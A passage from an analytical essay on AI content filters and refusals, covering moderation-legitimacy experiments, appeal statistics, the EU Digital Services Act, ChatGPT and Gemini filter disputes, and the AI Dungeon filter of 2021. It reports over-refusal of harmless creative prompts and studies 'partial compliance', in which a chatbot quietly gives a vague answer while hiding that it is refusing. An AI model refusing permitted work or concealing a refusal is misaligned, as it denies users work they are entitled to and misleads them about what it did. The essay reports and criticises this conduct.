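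Participants' comparisons showed mixed views of algorithms rather than a simple preference for humans. About half (51%) named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but 34% named it as the least trustworthy, almost the same share as chose the contractor. Some participants supported algorithms only if people could appeal to a human.

A larger experiment, reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), held the outcome constant. It asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of bodies that might decide whether online content was harmfully misleading, supposing they disagreed with the body's decision. Small panels of subject experts averaged 4.17 on a seven-point scale. A computer algorithm scored 1.2 points lower, and a coin flip and the head of the social media company each scored 1.4 points lower. Large juries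 of ordinary people could match the experts if the jurors had passed a knowledge test and discussed the content.

So the choice of decision-maker can matter even to people who dislike the decision. The gap between experts and algorithms was about a fifth of the scale here, compared with less than a tenth in Pan's experiment. The study's design probably accounts for some of the difference, because each participant rated 20 bodies and compared them in pairs, which draws attention to who is deciding. The ranking is still unfavorable for AI companies, because a filter on a commercial AI service is an algorithm that answers to the head of a company, and algorithms and company heads were two of the three lowest-rated options.

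### A reason, a link or nothing

Giving the specific reason for a removal is easier than providing a panel of experts. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of giving specific reasons in a preregistered experiment (with hypotheses published before data collection) on 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a human employee, such as "John", or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice gave the specific reason, linked to the community guidelines or said only that the post had broken the rules.

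The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, starting from an algorithm that removes a profane post and gives no specific reason. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| Change | Fairness of outcome | Fairness of process | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech instead of profanity | +0.92 | +0.59 | +0.37 |
| Human instead of algorithm | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.35 |
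| Link to the guidelines | −0.28 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Specific reason | no clear effect | no clear effect | +0.41 |

Giving the reason made the process seem more transparent but no fairer. Linking to the guidelines made the outcome seem less fair than giving no information did, and it also lowered trust (−0.26). The drop in perceived outcome fairness occurred mainly when the moderator was an algorithm. Many AI services respond to a blocked prompt in this way, with an automated notice and a link to the content policy.

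In the top row, the procedure was identical for hate speech and profanity, but people thought it fairer when it removed hate speech. Participants who agreed with the post also rated the process as less fair. People seem to have judged the process partly by whether they approved of the result. This is direct evidence for the worry about Tyler's Chicago interviews, that ratings of fair procedure include some satisfaction with the outcome.

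These participants were bystanders, and the algorithm had always identified the offensive post correctly. But when a filter refuses a creator's innocent prompt, the creator is directly affected, the decision is wrong, and any specific reason given for it would also be wrong. Gonçalves and colleagues note that people tend to penalise algorithms more than humans for mistakes.

### Contestable decisions on TikTok

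The preregistered experiment in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* extended this research to Indonesia and Pakistan, where norms about speech are much more conservative. In the experiment, 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan judged moderation decisions about morally, emotionally and politically charged content. The researchers varied who made the decision (an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society organisation), whether users could contest it, and whether it matched what the participant wanted.

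In both countries, perceived legitimacy rose most consistently when the decision matched the participant's preference. The source of the decision and whether participants could contest it had limited effects on their own, with only marginal benefits in Indonesia. Algorithmic decisions that participants could contest had the highest perceived legitimacy when participants liked the decision, but their legitimacy dropped significantly when participants disliked it.

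That is nearly the opposite of what an appeal is supposed to do, since only people who dislike a decision have reason to use one. People may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the company doubts its own algorithm, or they may resent having to correct it. Both explanations are guesses. The result also comes from people who only read about decisions, so it doesn't show how people feel after going through an appeal and winning.

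Outcomes mattered more in the experiments than in the Twitter survey, but differences in design may account for much of the disagreement. Everyone in the survey had lost a tweet, so the outcome hardly varied, and people reported on treatment they had received themselves. In the experiments, the outcome varied a great deal, while the procedure was a sentence or two about someone else's post. A creator facing a filter has a real loss of their own, as in the survey, but the procedure they encounter is often only a sentence or two, as in the experiments. At first, then, the loss probably matters more than the procedure. None of these experiments could measure whether good treatment would later soften the loss.

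### What an appeal can correct

Appeals can be useful even if they do nothing for people's feelings. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, lists correcting wrong decisions first among the purposes of appeals. Appeals also give users a voice and show the company where people misunderstand its policies. This last benefit could be considerable for AI filters. If horror writers win most of their appeals, the company can adjust the filter for all horror writers. Those who never complained would notice fewer refusals without knowing that appeals had contributed, so no survey about the fairness of appeals would detect the improvement.

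Companies often report how well appeals work through a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. This rate is easy to misread because it excludes decisions that nobody appeals. The earlier hypothetical filter stopped 19,980 innocent prompts and 950 that broke the rule. Suppose 5% of the innocent users and 2% of the rule-breakers appeal, and the reviewers never make a mistake. They receive 999 valid appeals and 19 invalid ones, and reverse 98% of the appealed decisions. The other 18,981 innocent prompts, or 95% of those wrongly blocked, remain blocked, even though the reversal rate suggests a disastrous filter with an excellent appeal system.

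If half of the rule-breakers appeal, perhaps because they have nothing to lose, the reviewers receive 475 bad appeals along with the same 999 good ones. The reversal rate falls to 68%, although the filter and the reviewers are as accurate as before. Because the rate depends heavily on who appeals, it makes little sense to compare companies' reversal rates without knowing how many people appealed and how hard it was.

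Making appeals slightly harder can help reviewers. Atreja and colleagues ran a four-month randomised experiment in r/pics, a subreddit with more than 29 million members, in which some banned users had to answer extra questions before a moderator would see their appeal. About 70% of the users given these questions gave up, but moderators granted roughly as many appeals as under the ordinary process. Those who gave up were disproportionately people with insincere or abusive appeals.

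An AI service could not simply copy this. Somebody banned from a community may be willing to answer a few questions to get back in, but a creator who can reword a refused prompt will probably not bother. Appeals seem more useful when the loss lasts, such as when a company suspends an account or deletes a character someone spent months developing. For a single refused prompt, an immediate second check by a better model would probably correct more mistakes than an appeal form would.

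### What European law requires

Until recently, companies could decide whether to offer appeals or other elements of fair procedure. EU DisinfoLab (2022) reviewed Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter and found that all four had some form of appeal, but that the scope varied and the companies did not report on appeals comprehensively. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, made several elements of fair procedure legal duties. It protects users in the EU wherever the company is based.

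Some kinds of service have more duties than others. Article 14 covers all intermediary services, which carry or store information for their users. These services must explain in plain language what restrictions they place on the information users provide and what tools they use to enforce them, including algorithms and human review. They must also tell users about significant changes to their terms and apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.

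Under Article 17, hosting services, meaning those that store information at a user's request, must also give a user a specific explanation when they remove or restrict the user's material, or suspend the user's account, because the material is illegal or breaks their terms. The explanation must state the facts and the rule the service relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision.

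Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision and must reverse the decision if the complaint is well founded. Software may make the original decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, offers free human review of platforms' decisions, according to its *New EU Digital Right*. Platforms must cooperate with these bodies in good faith but do not have to accept the result. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from both articles, so some of the smaller services that creators use may not be covered.

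The Act also requires larger companies to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. This partly addresses EU DisinfoLab's criticism, but the figures cover only decisions that users chose to appeal.

### Does the law cover a refused prompt?

The Act does not list AI generators among the services it covers, so whether it applies to them depends on its general definitions. Its rights to reasons, complaints and outside review all concern what a company does to information a user has provided. These rights plainly apply if a user publishes a generated picture in a public gallery and the company takes it down. When the company refuses to make a picture, it has not removed or hidden anything the user stored. The user did provide the prompt, but it usually stays in the chat history, where the user can still read it. The picture, if one was made, came from the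 company's model.

A creator's best counter-argument would rely on another part of Article 17, which requires a company to give reasons when it suspends its service "in whole or in part" because of information the user provided. Refusing a prompt could count as withholding part of the service. But "suspends" more naturally describes cutting someone off for a time than turning down a single request, especially when the user can immediately send another prompt. Even if the argument succeeded, the creator would gain only a right to reasons. The rights to complain and to go to an outside body apply only to online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, and a private chat with a bot does not do that.

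On this reading, the rights available in late 2026 look roughly like this:

| Company's decision | Statement of reasons | Complaint and outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a prompt or blocks the output | Probably not | Probably not |
| Removes a published image, character or model | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small |
| Suspends an account on a service with a public gallery | Yes | Yes, unless the company is small |
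| Suspends an account on a private chatbot | Yes, if storing chats makes it a hosting service | Probably not |

The distinction gives companies an awkward incentive to block pictures at the prompt rather than remove them later. A company that removes a generated picture from its gallery owes the user an explanation and a complaint procedure. If it blocks the same picture at the prompt, it probably owes the user neither, although the user has lost more.

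## Refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots

Because European law probably gives people no right to reasons for a refused prompt, each company decides how its chatbot refuses. The chatbot can refuse without explanation, give a reason, suggest an alternative, or do part of the task without mentioning the rest. Experiments suggest that a reason makes a refusal somewhat easier to accept and that partial help makes it much easier. The evidence from live services is less clear. When ChatGPT and Gemini became stricter in 2025 and 2026, creators complained about losing harmless scenes and about not being warned.

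### Five answers to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of answering a doubtful request. Its 480 paid participants, all in the United States, each judged eight chatbot replies. The requests looked innocent, but participants were given a motive to imagine. One request was for classic jokes that had stood the test of time. Some participants imagined being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and others imagined wanting jokes to offend particular groups.

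GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies in advance. A flat refusal declined in one sentence, and an explained refusal added the reason. A redirection declined but offered related, safer information. A full answer gave people everything they had asked for. The researchers also tested what they call partial compliance, a reply that gave general information without usable specifics and did not mention the omission.

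Each participant saw four full answers and one reply in each of the other four styles. For half of the participants, the chatbot helped when the motive was harmless and refused when it was harmful, and for the other half it did the opposite. Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales. The averages below are sums of the paper's regression coefficients.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
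|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial help | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Giving a reason for a refusal closed 58% of the gap in perceived transparency between a flat refusal and a full answer, but only 22% of the gap in satisfaction. Partial help closed 59% of the satisfaction gap. It raised frustration by 1.1 points over a full answer, compared with 2.9 for a flat refusal, so the researchers say it cuts negative reactions by more than half. Redirection did about as well as an explained refusal, except that people found it less transparent.

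Gonçalves and colleagues similarly found that giving a specific reason for deleting a post made the process seem more transparent but no fairer. In the chatbot experiment, giving a reason also raised ratings of ethical appropriateness by about 0.9 of a point. But people were much more satisfied with a vague answer and no reason than with a reason and no answer.

How well a reply matched people's expectations about what the chatbot should share was the best predictor of every rating, and it was associated with 73% of the variation in satisfaction. This is weak evidence that companies should manage expectations, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction on the same form, and someone who likes a reply will probably also say that it was what they expected. The 73% also can't be the separate contribution of the match, because the four percentages that the paper gives for satisfaction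 add up to about 128%. A better test would be to tell some people in advance what the chatbot won't do and see whether they mind a refusal less.

### Deserved and undeserved refusals

Zheng and colleagues report that the imagined motive had a negligible effect and that people preferred a full answer regardless. Participants rated full help with a harmful purpose only about 0.3 of a point less appropriate than full help with a harmless one. This finding is not alarming, because the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. One question was "How do vaccines work?", which seems unreasonable to refuse even in the harmful version, where the person asking was writing a speech against vaccines.

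The experiment therefore can't show whether people would want a chatbot to help with an obviously harmful request. It is better evidence about over-blocking, since creators complain about chatbots refusing innocent-looking requests.

The paper also concludes that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones, but its own figures suggest the opposite. Its regression has a term for whether the reply suited the motive. The motive and the type of reply, which are already in the model, fully determine that term, so the individual coefficients have no clear meaning, although their sums do. By those sums, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points for people with a harmless motive and by about 3 points for people with a harmful one.

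These figures give a rough idea of how much fairness matters compared with losing the chatbot's help. When the chatbot refused, satisfaction fell by about 3 points among people who were imagining a bad purpose, and so had little to complain about, and by about one point more when the refusal was undeserved. The extra point may be slightly too high, because people whose harmless requests were refused also saw the same chatbot help with harmful ones, which would itself be annoying. Participants also had no real goals, and the researchers could not check whether they stuck to their assigned motives.

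### Partial help and candour

Partial help, as Zheng and colleagues define it, hides the refusal from the user. The reply "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", and the researchers instructed GPT-4o not to state that it was refusing any part of the request. Participants nevertheless rated it slightly more transparent than the explained refusal (4.4 against 4.3), so the style that best hid a refusal got the highest transparency score of any refusal. This score can't be a measure of candour, because participants were judging how transparent the reply seemed and had no way of knowing what it had left out.

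Creators could lose a good deal when a chatbot gives a weakened answer instead of openly refusing. A novelist who asks for a frightening scene and gets a bland one may conclude that the model writes badly, then spend an hour rewording a prompt that was never going to work. Without a stated refusal or rule, the novelist has nothing to appeal or dispute. The company's refusal statistics would also improve, because these answers would not be counted as refusals.

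The benefit may also be smaller for fiction. All 20 questions in the study were requests for information or existing material, such as song lyrics, and none were for new writing. General advice about lighting a fire without matches is still useful, but a general description of a murder scene doesn't give a writer the scene they requested.

The researchers defend vague refusals on the grounds that people often refuse vaguely to be polite. This defence has some merit, since an explained refusal also implies that the person may have bad intentions, which is insulting when they don't. But a friend who gives a vague answer usually expects the other person to recognise it as a refusal, and chatbot users can't do that unless they know what the model could have written.

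Companies could avoid the problem by stating what a partial reply leaves out, but the experiment did not test this. If such replies scored nearly as well as those that hid the refusal, companies would gain almost nothing by hiding it. If they scored much worse, part of the benefit of partial help came from people not noticing the refusal.

For now, chatbots seldom use the hidden version either. The researchers tested nine models and found that partial help was less common than other kinds of refusal. They also found that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training to teach it to produce high-scoring ones, often ranked partial help last. But the chatbots often gave full answers to the innocent-looking questions when the prompt included a harmless motive.

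### Creative writers and app reviewers

People who write with AI may react differently from participants imagining a motive. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests from their own unfinished work, one each for planning, drafting and revising. Each writer first saw a chatbot fulfil the requests and then read at least 18 refusals of them. The refusals came in five tones, from romantic to harshly critical, and in one version the chatbot asked about the writer's motive before declining. Every refusal gave two reasons, one about the limits of AI and one about why the request was inappropriate, and suggested three alternatives.

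Qin and colleagues studied whether a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, for reasons other than safety, could get writers to think about how much they relied on AI. Writers were more willing to do so when the reason for the refusal agreed with something they already believed. They tended to accept refusals to come up with ideas, because many thought originality should come from the writer, but to dislike refusals to correct grammar or look up facts. Similarly, in the experiments on deleted posts, people's agreement with the decision mattered more than the procedure.

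Most of the writers agreed that a refusal should come with both an explanation and alternatives, but they disagreed about almost everything else. One thought that a refusal early on, when ideas are unclear, might make people give up, while another disliked refusals that came after the thinking was done. Some found explanations that a request was inappropriate "caring", but a writer who regarded AI as a tool found them "scolding". A single refusal message for everyone will therefore annoy some people with its tone.

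The writers were probably more tolerant than ordinary users. The researchers recruited them through social media and word of mouth, and they were aged 20 to 33. Eighteen had already used AI for creative writing. All had agreed to a paid session about refusals and had already seen the chatbot do what they asked, so they lost nothing when it refused, unlike a subscriber who is refused in the middle of a chapter.

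App reviews probably err in the other direction. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, 77% of reviews mentioning filters expressed frustration and 6% wanted more blocking. People rarely review a filter that works, since they never see the unwanted explicit replies it blocks, so the 6% probably understates how many people the filters help. The study covers over a million Google Play reviews of 171 apps, but the percentages are based only on reviews that the researchers read themselves. They read 762 across all topics, so the number about filters must be smaller.

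Content policy and censorship came up in only 2.2% of Google store reviews and 5.5% of Apple store reviews for the 59 apps available in both. Those reviews averaged about 2.5 stars out of five, among the lowest scores for any topic. Over the years, requests for more freedom to create mature content have grown faster than requests for stricter moderation.

Developers replied to only about 5% of Google Play reviews on content policy, compared with 12% across all the AI topics in the study. The reply rate for content policy rose from 3% in 2019 to 20% in 2026, so developers may be starting to take these complaints more seriously. However, most replies in the study were generic, such as thanks for the feedback or a request for more details.

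Creators can't necessarily avoid wrongful refusals by choosing a better model. Claude Fable 5 had the second-highest overall score in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* but blocked four harmless prompts. Some refusals in the benchmark had nothing to do with safety. When testers asked some reasoning models to fill the gaps in a half-designed story, the models declined because they would be making things up. The testers solved this by telling the models that their role was narrative designer.

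### ChatGPT's stricter model and the promised adult mode

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out its reply. Later that month, users who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that other models were writing some of the replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the company was testing the system, that it switched models one message at a time, and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

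OpenAI had therefore announced the measure, but as one for people in distress, so somebody writing a sad scene had no particular reason to think it applied to them. OpenAI explained how the switching worked only after users had complained. The switch also resembles hidden partial help, since the user still gets a reply and may not realise that anything has changed.

Writers complained on OpenAI's forum about tighter limits. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a paying subscriber complained that the model was stricter than the written policy and described losing the ability to write intense but non-explicit scenes for a project that had taken months. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a user reported that ChatGPT had refused to continue a romance because the characters were holding hands. Neither thread shows that the switching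 was the cause. Part of the problem is that users could not distinguish it from a change to the model or to a separate filter.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the discontent by admitting that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and less enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised verified adults more freedom, which TechSpot reported would include erotica, although Altman insisted that ChatGPT would not become a porn generator. Users who had been asking for an adult mode seemed to have succeeded.

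The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic content feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot reported that OpenAI was concentrating on other products. In September 2026, the Brazilian outlet Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits still applied.

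The restrictions on younger users did go ahead in August 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies to every user it detects as under 18. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI tries to enrol young users automatically. Altman had presented age checks as the way to give adults more freedom, but by September 2026 their main effect was to restrict people the system took for teenagers.

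Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely* reports complaints from adults whom ChatGPT's age-prediction system misclassified as minors after its introduction in January 2026. They could correct the mistake by proving their age through an outside company, Persona. This is one of the few real appeals available to chatbot users, and it probably works well because a document can prove someone's age. But users have to give up some privacy, and the appeal doesn't help an adult whose harmless scene the ordinary filter has blocked.

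OpenAI may have been right to delay adult mode. An error in age prediction could let a child into explicit conversations, and the company had reason to worry about people becoming attached to a chatbot. Its handling of the promise is harder to defend, because it set dates, missed them and then stopped setting them. The objections that seem to have influenced the company came from staff, advisers and investors, although it has separately invited the public to comment on its rules. Users lost nothing in March 2026, because they had never had the feature. But if people judge a refusal against what they expect, five months of expecting adult mode probably made the old limits harder to accept.

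### Gemini's erased replies

The best-documented dispute about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, began in March 2026 and concerns AI Studio, a website where developers try out the models. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a long-standing user explained that the filter used to stop a reply where it found a problem, so writers could keep the text up to that point and continue from there. The user said the filter was now deleting the whole reply, sometimes after most of it had appeared.

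Even if the rule about what Gemini may write had stayed the same, writers' losses would still have grown. Deleting a whole scene is worse than filtering a small part of it, because the writer also loses the evidence of what went wrong. Reddit's Post Guidance, by contrast, blocks a post early and lets its author keep the draft.

Users also felt they had less control than the site implied. AI Studio lets them set how strictly it filters several kinds of content, but people reported that changing these settings made little difference. One poster read the user agreement and found nothing that explained the blocks. A setting that doesn't work could well be worse than no setting, because people who have turned the filter off have a specific reason to feel that the company has misled them.

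A reply that other users treated as Google's official response asked for a screen recording and added, "Generally, AI Studio is not a creative writing platform." It suggested that the filter was probably working as intended. Users had mostly claimed that their text was harmless, but the reply addressed the site's purpose instead. One user pointed out that the filter blocked text unpredictably, so users would have to record every session to capture a block. Others posted examples anyway, and one reported a block on a prompt about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother.

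Later posters in the same thread described unpredictable decisions. One wrote that the filter had blocked a prompt in Persian but allowed the same prompt in English. Another got an answer after changing the digit 2 to the word "second". Several found that the Gemini app accepted text that AI Studio had blocked. One user found that retrying nearly always worked and estimated that at least 70% of the blocks were mistakes. That estimate is plausible because false positives can easily outnumber correct blocks when violations are rare.

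Some of this may be less arbitrary than it looks. A language model usually writes something different each time, so a filter that checks the reply can apply one rule consistently and still block the first attempt but not the second. But users can't see the deleted text, so they can't compare the two. The difference between Persian and English would be a more serious fault, because it would make the service worse for people according to the language they write in. The evidence for it is one user's tests, although others in the thread suspected the same thing.

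Users reported that blocked replies counted towards their daily limit, so a subscriber could use up a day's allowance on failed attempts. Several asked Google to credit blocked requests back to their allowance, which would be simple because the company's system records each block. This would stop the company's mistakes from using up the allowance, though it would not change the rule or make the filter more accurate. The posters had found no way to dispute a block. By late November 2026 the thread had more than 300 replies. Not all were hostile, and one writer of intimate roleplay thought the filter had become milder over the previous two months.

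The evidence for a second change, to the Gemini app in August 2026, is weaker because it comes from users and a critical blog post, The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), rather than from an announcement by Google. The post traces the change to an update around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". It describes complaints on Google's support forum that Gemini had blocked fiction, including scenes that mentioned blood, and had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

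The blog also reports, citing an app-tracking site, that the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. That figure is weak evidence at best. An app with so many users could hardly lose 0.8 of a star overall in two weeks, so the lower number is presumably an average of new reviews, and an update that changes the model can annoy people for reasons unrelated to filters. The blog is also careless in places, giving one forum post two different dates, one of which is the day after the blog appeared. Users almost certainly did get more refusals they considered absurd, but it isn't clear whether Google deliberately tightened a filter, changed the model or introduced a fault.

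Workalizer's *Gemini's Content Filters* relays an answer from a Google Product Expert, a volunteer on the company's forums. The expert acknowledged that the filters sometimes make mistakes and advised people to send feedback with screenshots and logs. This feedback may well help Google improve the filter, but it doesn't help a user whose story the filter has just stopped.

Some creators asked for changes (voice), and others left (exit). In *Feedback: The AIRP Community Loves Gemini*, roleplay users praised the models and asked Google for filters that could tell fictional conflict from real harm, which suggests some loyalty. In the AI Studio thread, people said they were moving their projects to competitors. One disappointed writer had come to Gemini because ChatGPT had got worse. Someone writing alone can copy a half-finished story into another chatbot in a few minutes, though the next company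 may tighten its filter too.

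## AI Dungeon: the 2021 story filter

When the text game AI Dungeon began filtering its players' stories in April 2021, it had almost no competitors, whereas a writer who gives up on ChatGPT or Gemini today can choose among several other services. The players revolted anyway, and a rival service appeared within days. Many of the players journalists quoted accepted that Latitude, the game's maker, had to moderate something, but objected to how it did so. That makes the case a useful test of the procedural explanation, although the filter also reduced players' privacy and blocked some stories that the rule allowed.

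### A game built on another company's model

AI Dungeon works like Dungeons & Dragons with a language model as the game master. The player types what a character does, the model writes what happens next, and the story continues for as long as the player likes. Nick Walton released the game in December 2019, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reports that 100,000 people played in the first week, and that Walton soon co-founded Latitude to develop the game. In July 2020 Latitude moved to GPT-3, which produced much better writing. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service, so the game now depended on OpenAI's continued permission.

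OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Players used that freedom to write a lot of adult fiction, and the game's official forums had channels for discussing it. Latitude offered an optional "safe mode" for other players. As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company would rather help users avoid content they disliked than restrict it.

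The two companies give different accounts of what happened next. OpenAI told Wired that in April its new monitoring system had found players getting the game to produce sexual content involving minors, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in a later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, that it had learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and had itself raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then banned this content in its policy, a change Latitude supported. But Latitude says it had to choose between quickly writing its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence generally. It considered OpenAI's filters too restrictive for the game, so it wrote its own, rushing the work because it feared that OpenAI might shut it down.

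Latitude wrote this after changing its main supplier and had an interest in sharing the blame. Still, the short deadline fits OpenAI's statement that it wanted immediate action. Players could complain to Latitude, but Latitude could not have dropped the rule and kept GPT-3.

### A test that nobody announced

On April 26, 2021, some players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories, which was misleading because a filter had blocked the text. Latitude, the company behind the game, had said nothing, so players compared cases and speculated about censorship and privacy. In a blog post the next day, Latitude said it was testing a system to stop sexual content involving minors, including fantasy content, and admitted, "We did not communicate this test to the Community in advance." According to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators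 Reading Their Erotica*, the post acknowledged that even the platform's moderators had been caught off guard.

By then players had found many mistakes. The filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". It also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after the player had typed a swear word. A player whose character was a mother could not hug her children goodbye before work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first version as a blocklist, which would explain errors like these, because a blocklist matches words or phrases without regard to context. Players also posted screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but missed, so making it stricter or looser would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

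In June, Screen Rant (2021) was more positive about the filter, reporting that it seemed to work for the most part and that false flags "seem to be the exception". This is compatible with the complaints. When violations are rare, a filter that is usually right can still be wrong about most of what it stops, and a reviewer who tries a few adventures might never see an error.

The worst errors were bans for text that players hadn't written. Players discovered unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model (train it further for the game), and Latitude later found some in OpenAI's underlying model too. The game could therefore produce forbidden content that nobody had asked for, and the first filter banned accounts automatically. Latitude concedes that some players lost their accounts this way. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises the company for making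 players responsible for stories that its own system had co-written.

By Leventhal's criteria, this procedure was inaccurate and hard to correct. Walton told Vice that the company was working on a way for users to report false positives, which suggests the filter launched without an adequate one. Announcing the test beforehand would have spared players a day of rumours, but it would not have restored anyone's account.

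### Private stories and their readers

The blog post also said that Latitude would review what the filter flagged to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The company then explained on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if the filter had made a mistake. If the filter was right, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories" for further violations. Walton said that this happened in "very few cases".

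Human review made each false positive more harmful. Besides interrupting a scene, a mistaken flag could expose a private story to a Latitude employee, who had to read at least some of it to see that the flag was wrong. The promise to stop reading at that point was little comfort to users who had never expected anyone to read their stories.

Some of this writing was very private. One man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies his wife did not share. Another player, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, valued being able to pause or edit a scene and called the game "an excellent therapeutic tool". The player thought Latitude mainly wanted to shed its reputation for pornography, and objected to being watched, comparing the change to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

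The distinction between process and outcome does not fully account for privacy. Latitude's staff read players' stories as part of enforcing the rule, and this harmed players even when the decision was right. Clearer reasons for decisions would not have removed that harm. A more accurate filter would have reduced it by sending staff fewer innocent stories, but only ending the review could have removed it.

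Latitude later said that OpenAI had required it to moderate stories by hand, a reason that does not appear in the passages Vice quoted. Players who knew this might have blamed Latitude less, but they might also have trusted the arrangement less, because a company they had no dealings with was setting the terms on which people read their fiction.

### Two leaks

On April 28, two days after the test began, a security researcher published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021). The researcher had found a flaw that let anyone download unpublished stories at about 1,000 requests a minute, and had told Latitude on April 19. The same researcher had found this flaw once before. Latitude fixed it before the report came out, but players learned that strangers could have read their stories in the same week they learned that staff might read them.

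The researcher also reported on players' own input in 188,000 adventures created over four days in April, using word lists to class 46.3% as unsuitable for work and 31.4% as sexually explicit. These were lower bounds, according to the researcher, because the lists were incomplete, but word lists can also overcount, as had just happened with Latitude's filter. The researcher then wrote that almost half of the user base was involved. That does not follow, because the figures count adventures, with up to five from any one player, and a smaller group of keen writers could have produced a large share of them.

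Much of the game's fiction was private and sexual, which made a leak more dangerous than it would be for most games. Latitude says in *2021 API Vulnerability* that, as far as it knows, only the researcher used the flaw, and admits that it took too long to tell players.

A second leak followed in May, when about 100 excerpts from players' private stories appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at a firm that labelled data for OpenAI, which was trying to identify the kind of text the filter was meant to stop. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. Latitude was again slow to give players the explanation it owed them, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its communications at the time.

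The leaks make the revolt harder to explain. Latitude says players often remember the two as a single incident. Anger about the filter, the staff review and the leaks arose within about a month, and the same people were probably angry about all three.

### The revolt and the new services

Utah Business followed the reaction for three weeks. The game's rating on the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8 stars, fell to 2.6 and was still dropping. An unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively shut it down so they could sleep. Players filled the game's Reddit forum with hostile memes, and many said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

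The rating shows that a lot of people were angry, but it is a poor measure of how many. If the average had been 4.8 just before the filter and every new rating gave one star, a simple average would fall to 2.6 only after the new ratings outnumbered the earlier ones by more than a third. That is hard to believe of a game that had had over a million players, so the store was probably giving recent ratings extra weight. Utah Business also reports that players were deliberately driving the score down. The 4.8 was a peak, so some of the fall may have come before the filter.

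The numbers for the rival services are better evidence, though they don't show how many players AI Dungeon lost. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, launched in late April. Its Discord server gained more than 6,000 members within days, before there was a product to try. After about three months it had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers, according to CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power and was advertising that it did. OpenAI's website put AI Dungeon at more than 20,000 players a day in 2021. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that half of those players left, because people can subscribe to two services and a daily count misses most people who play only once a week.

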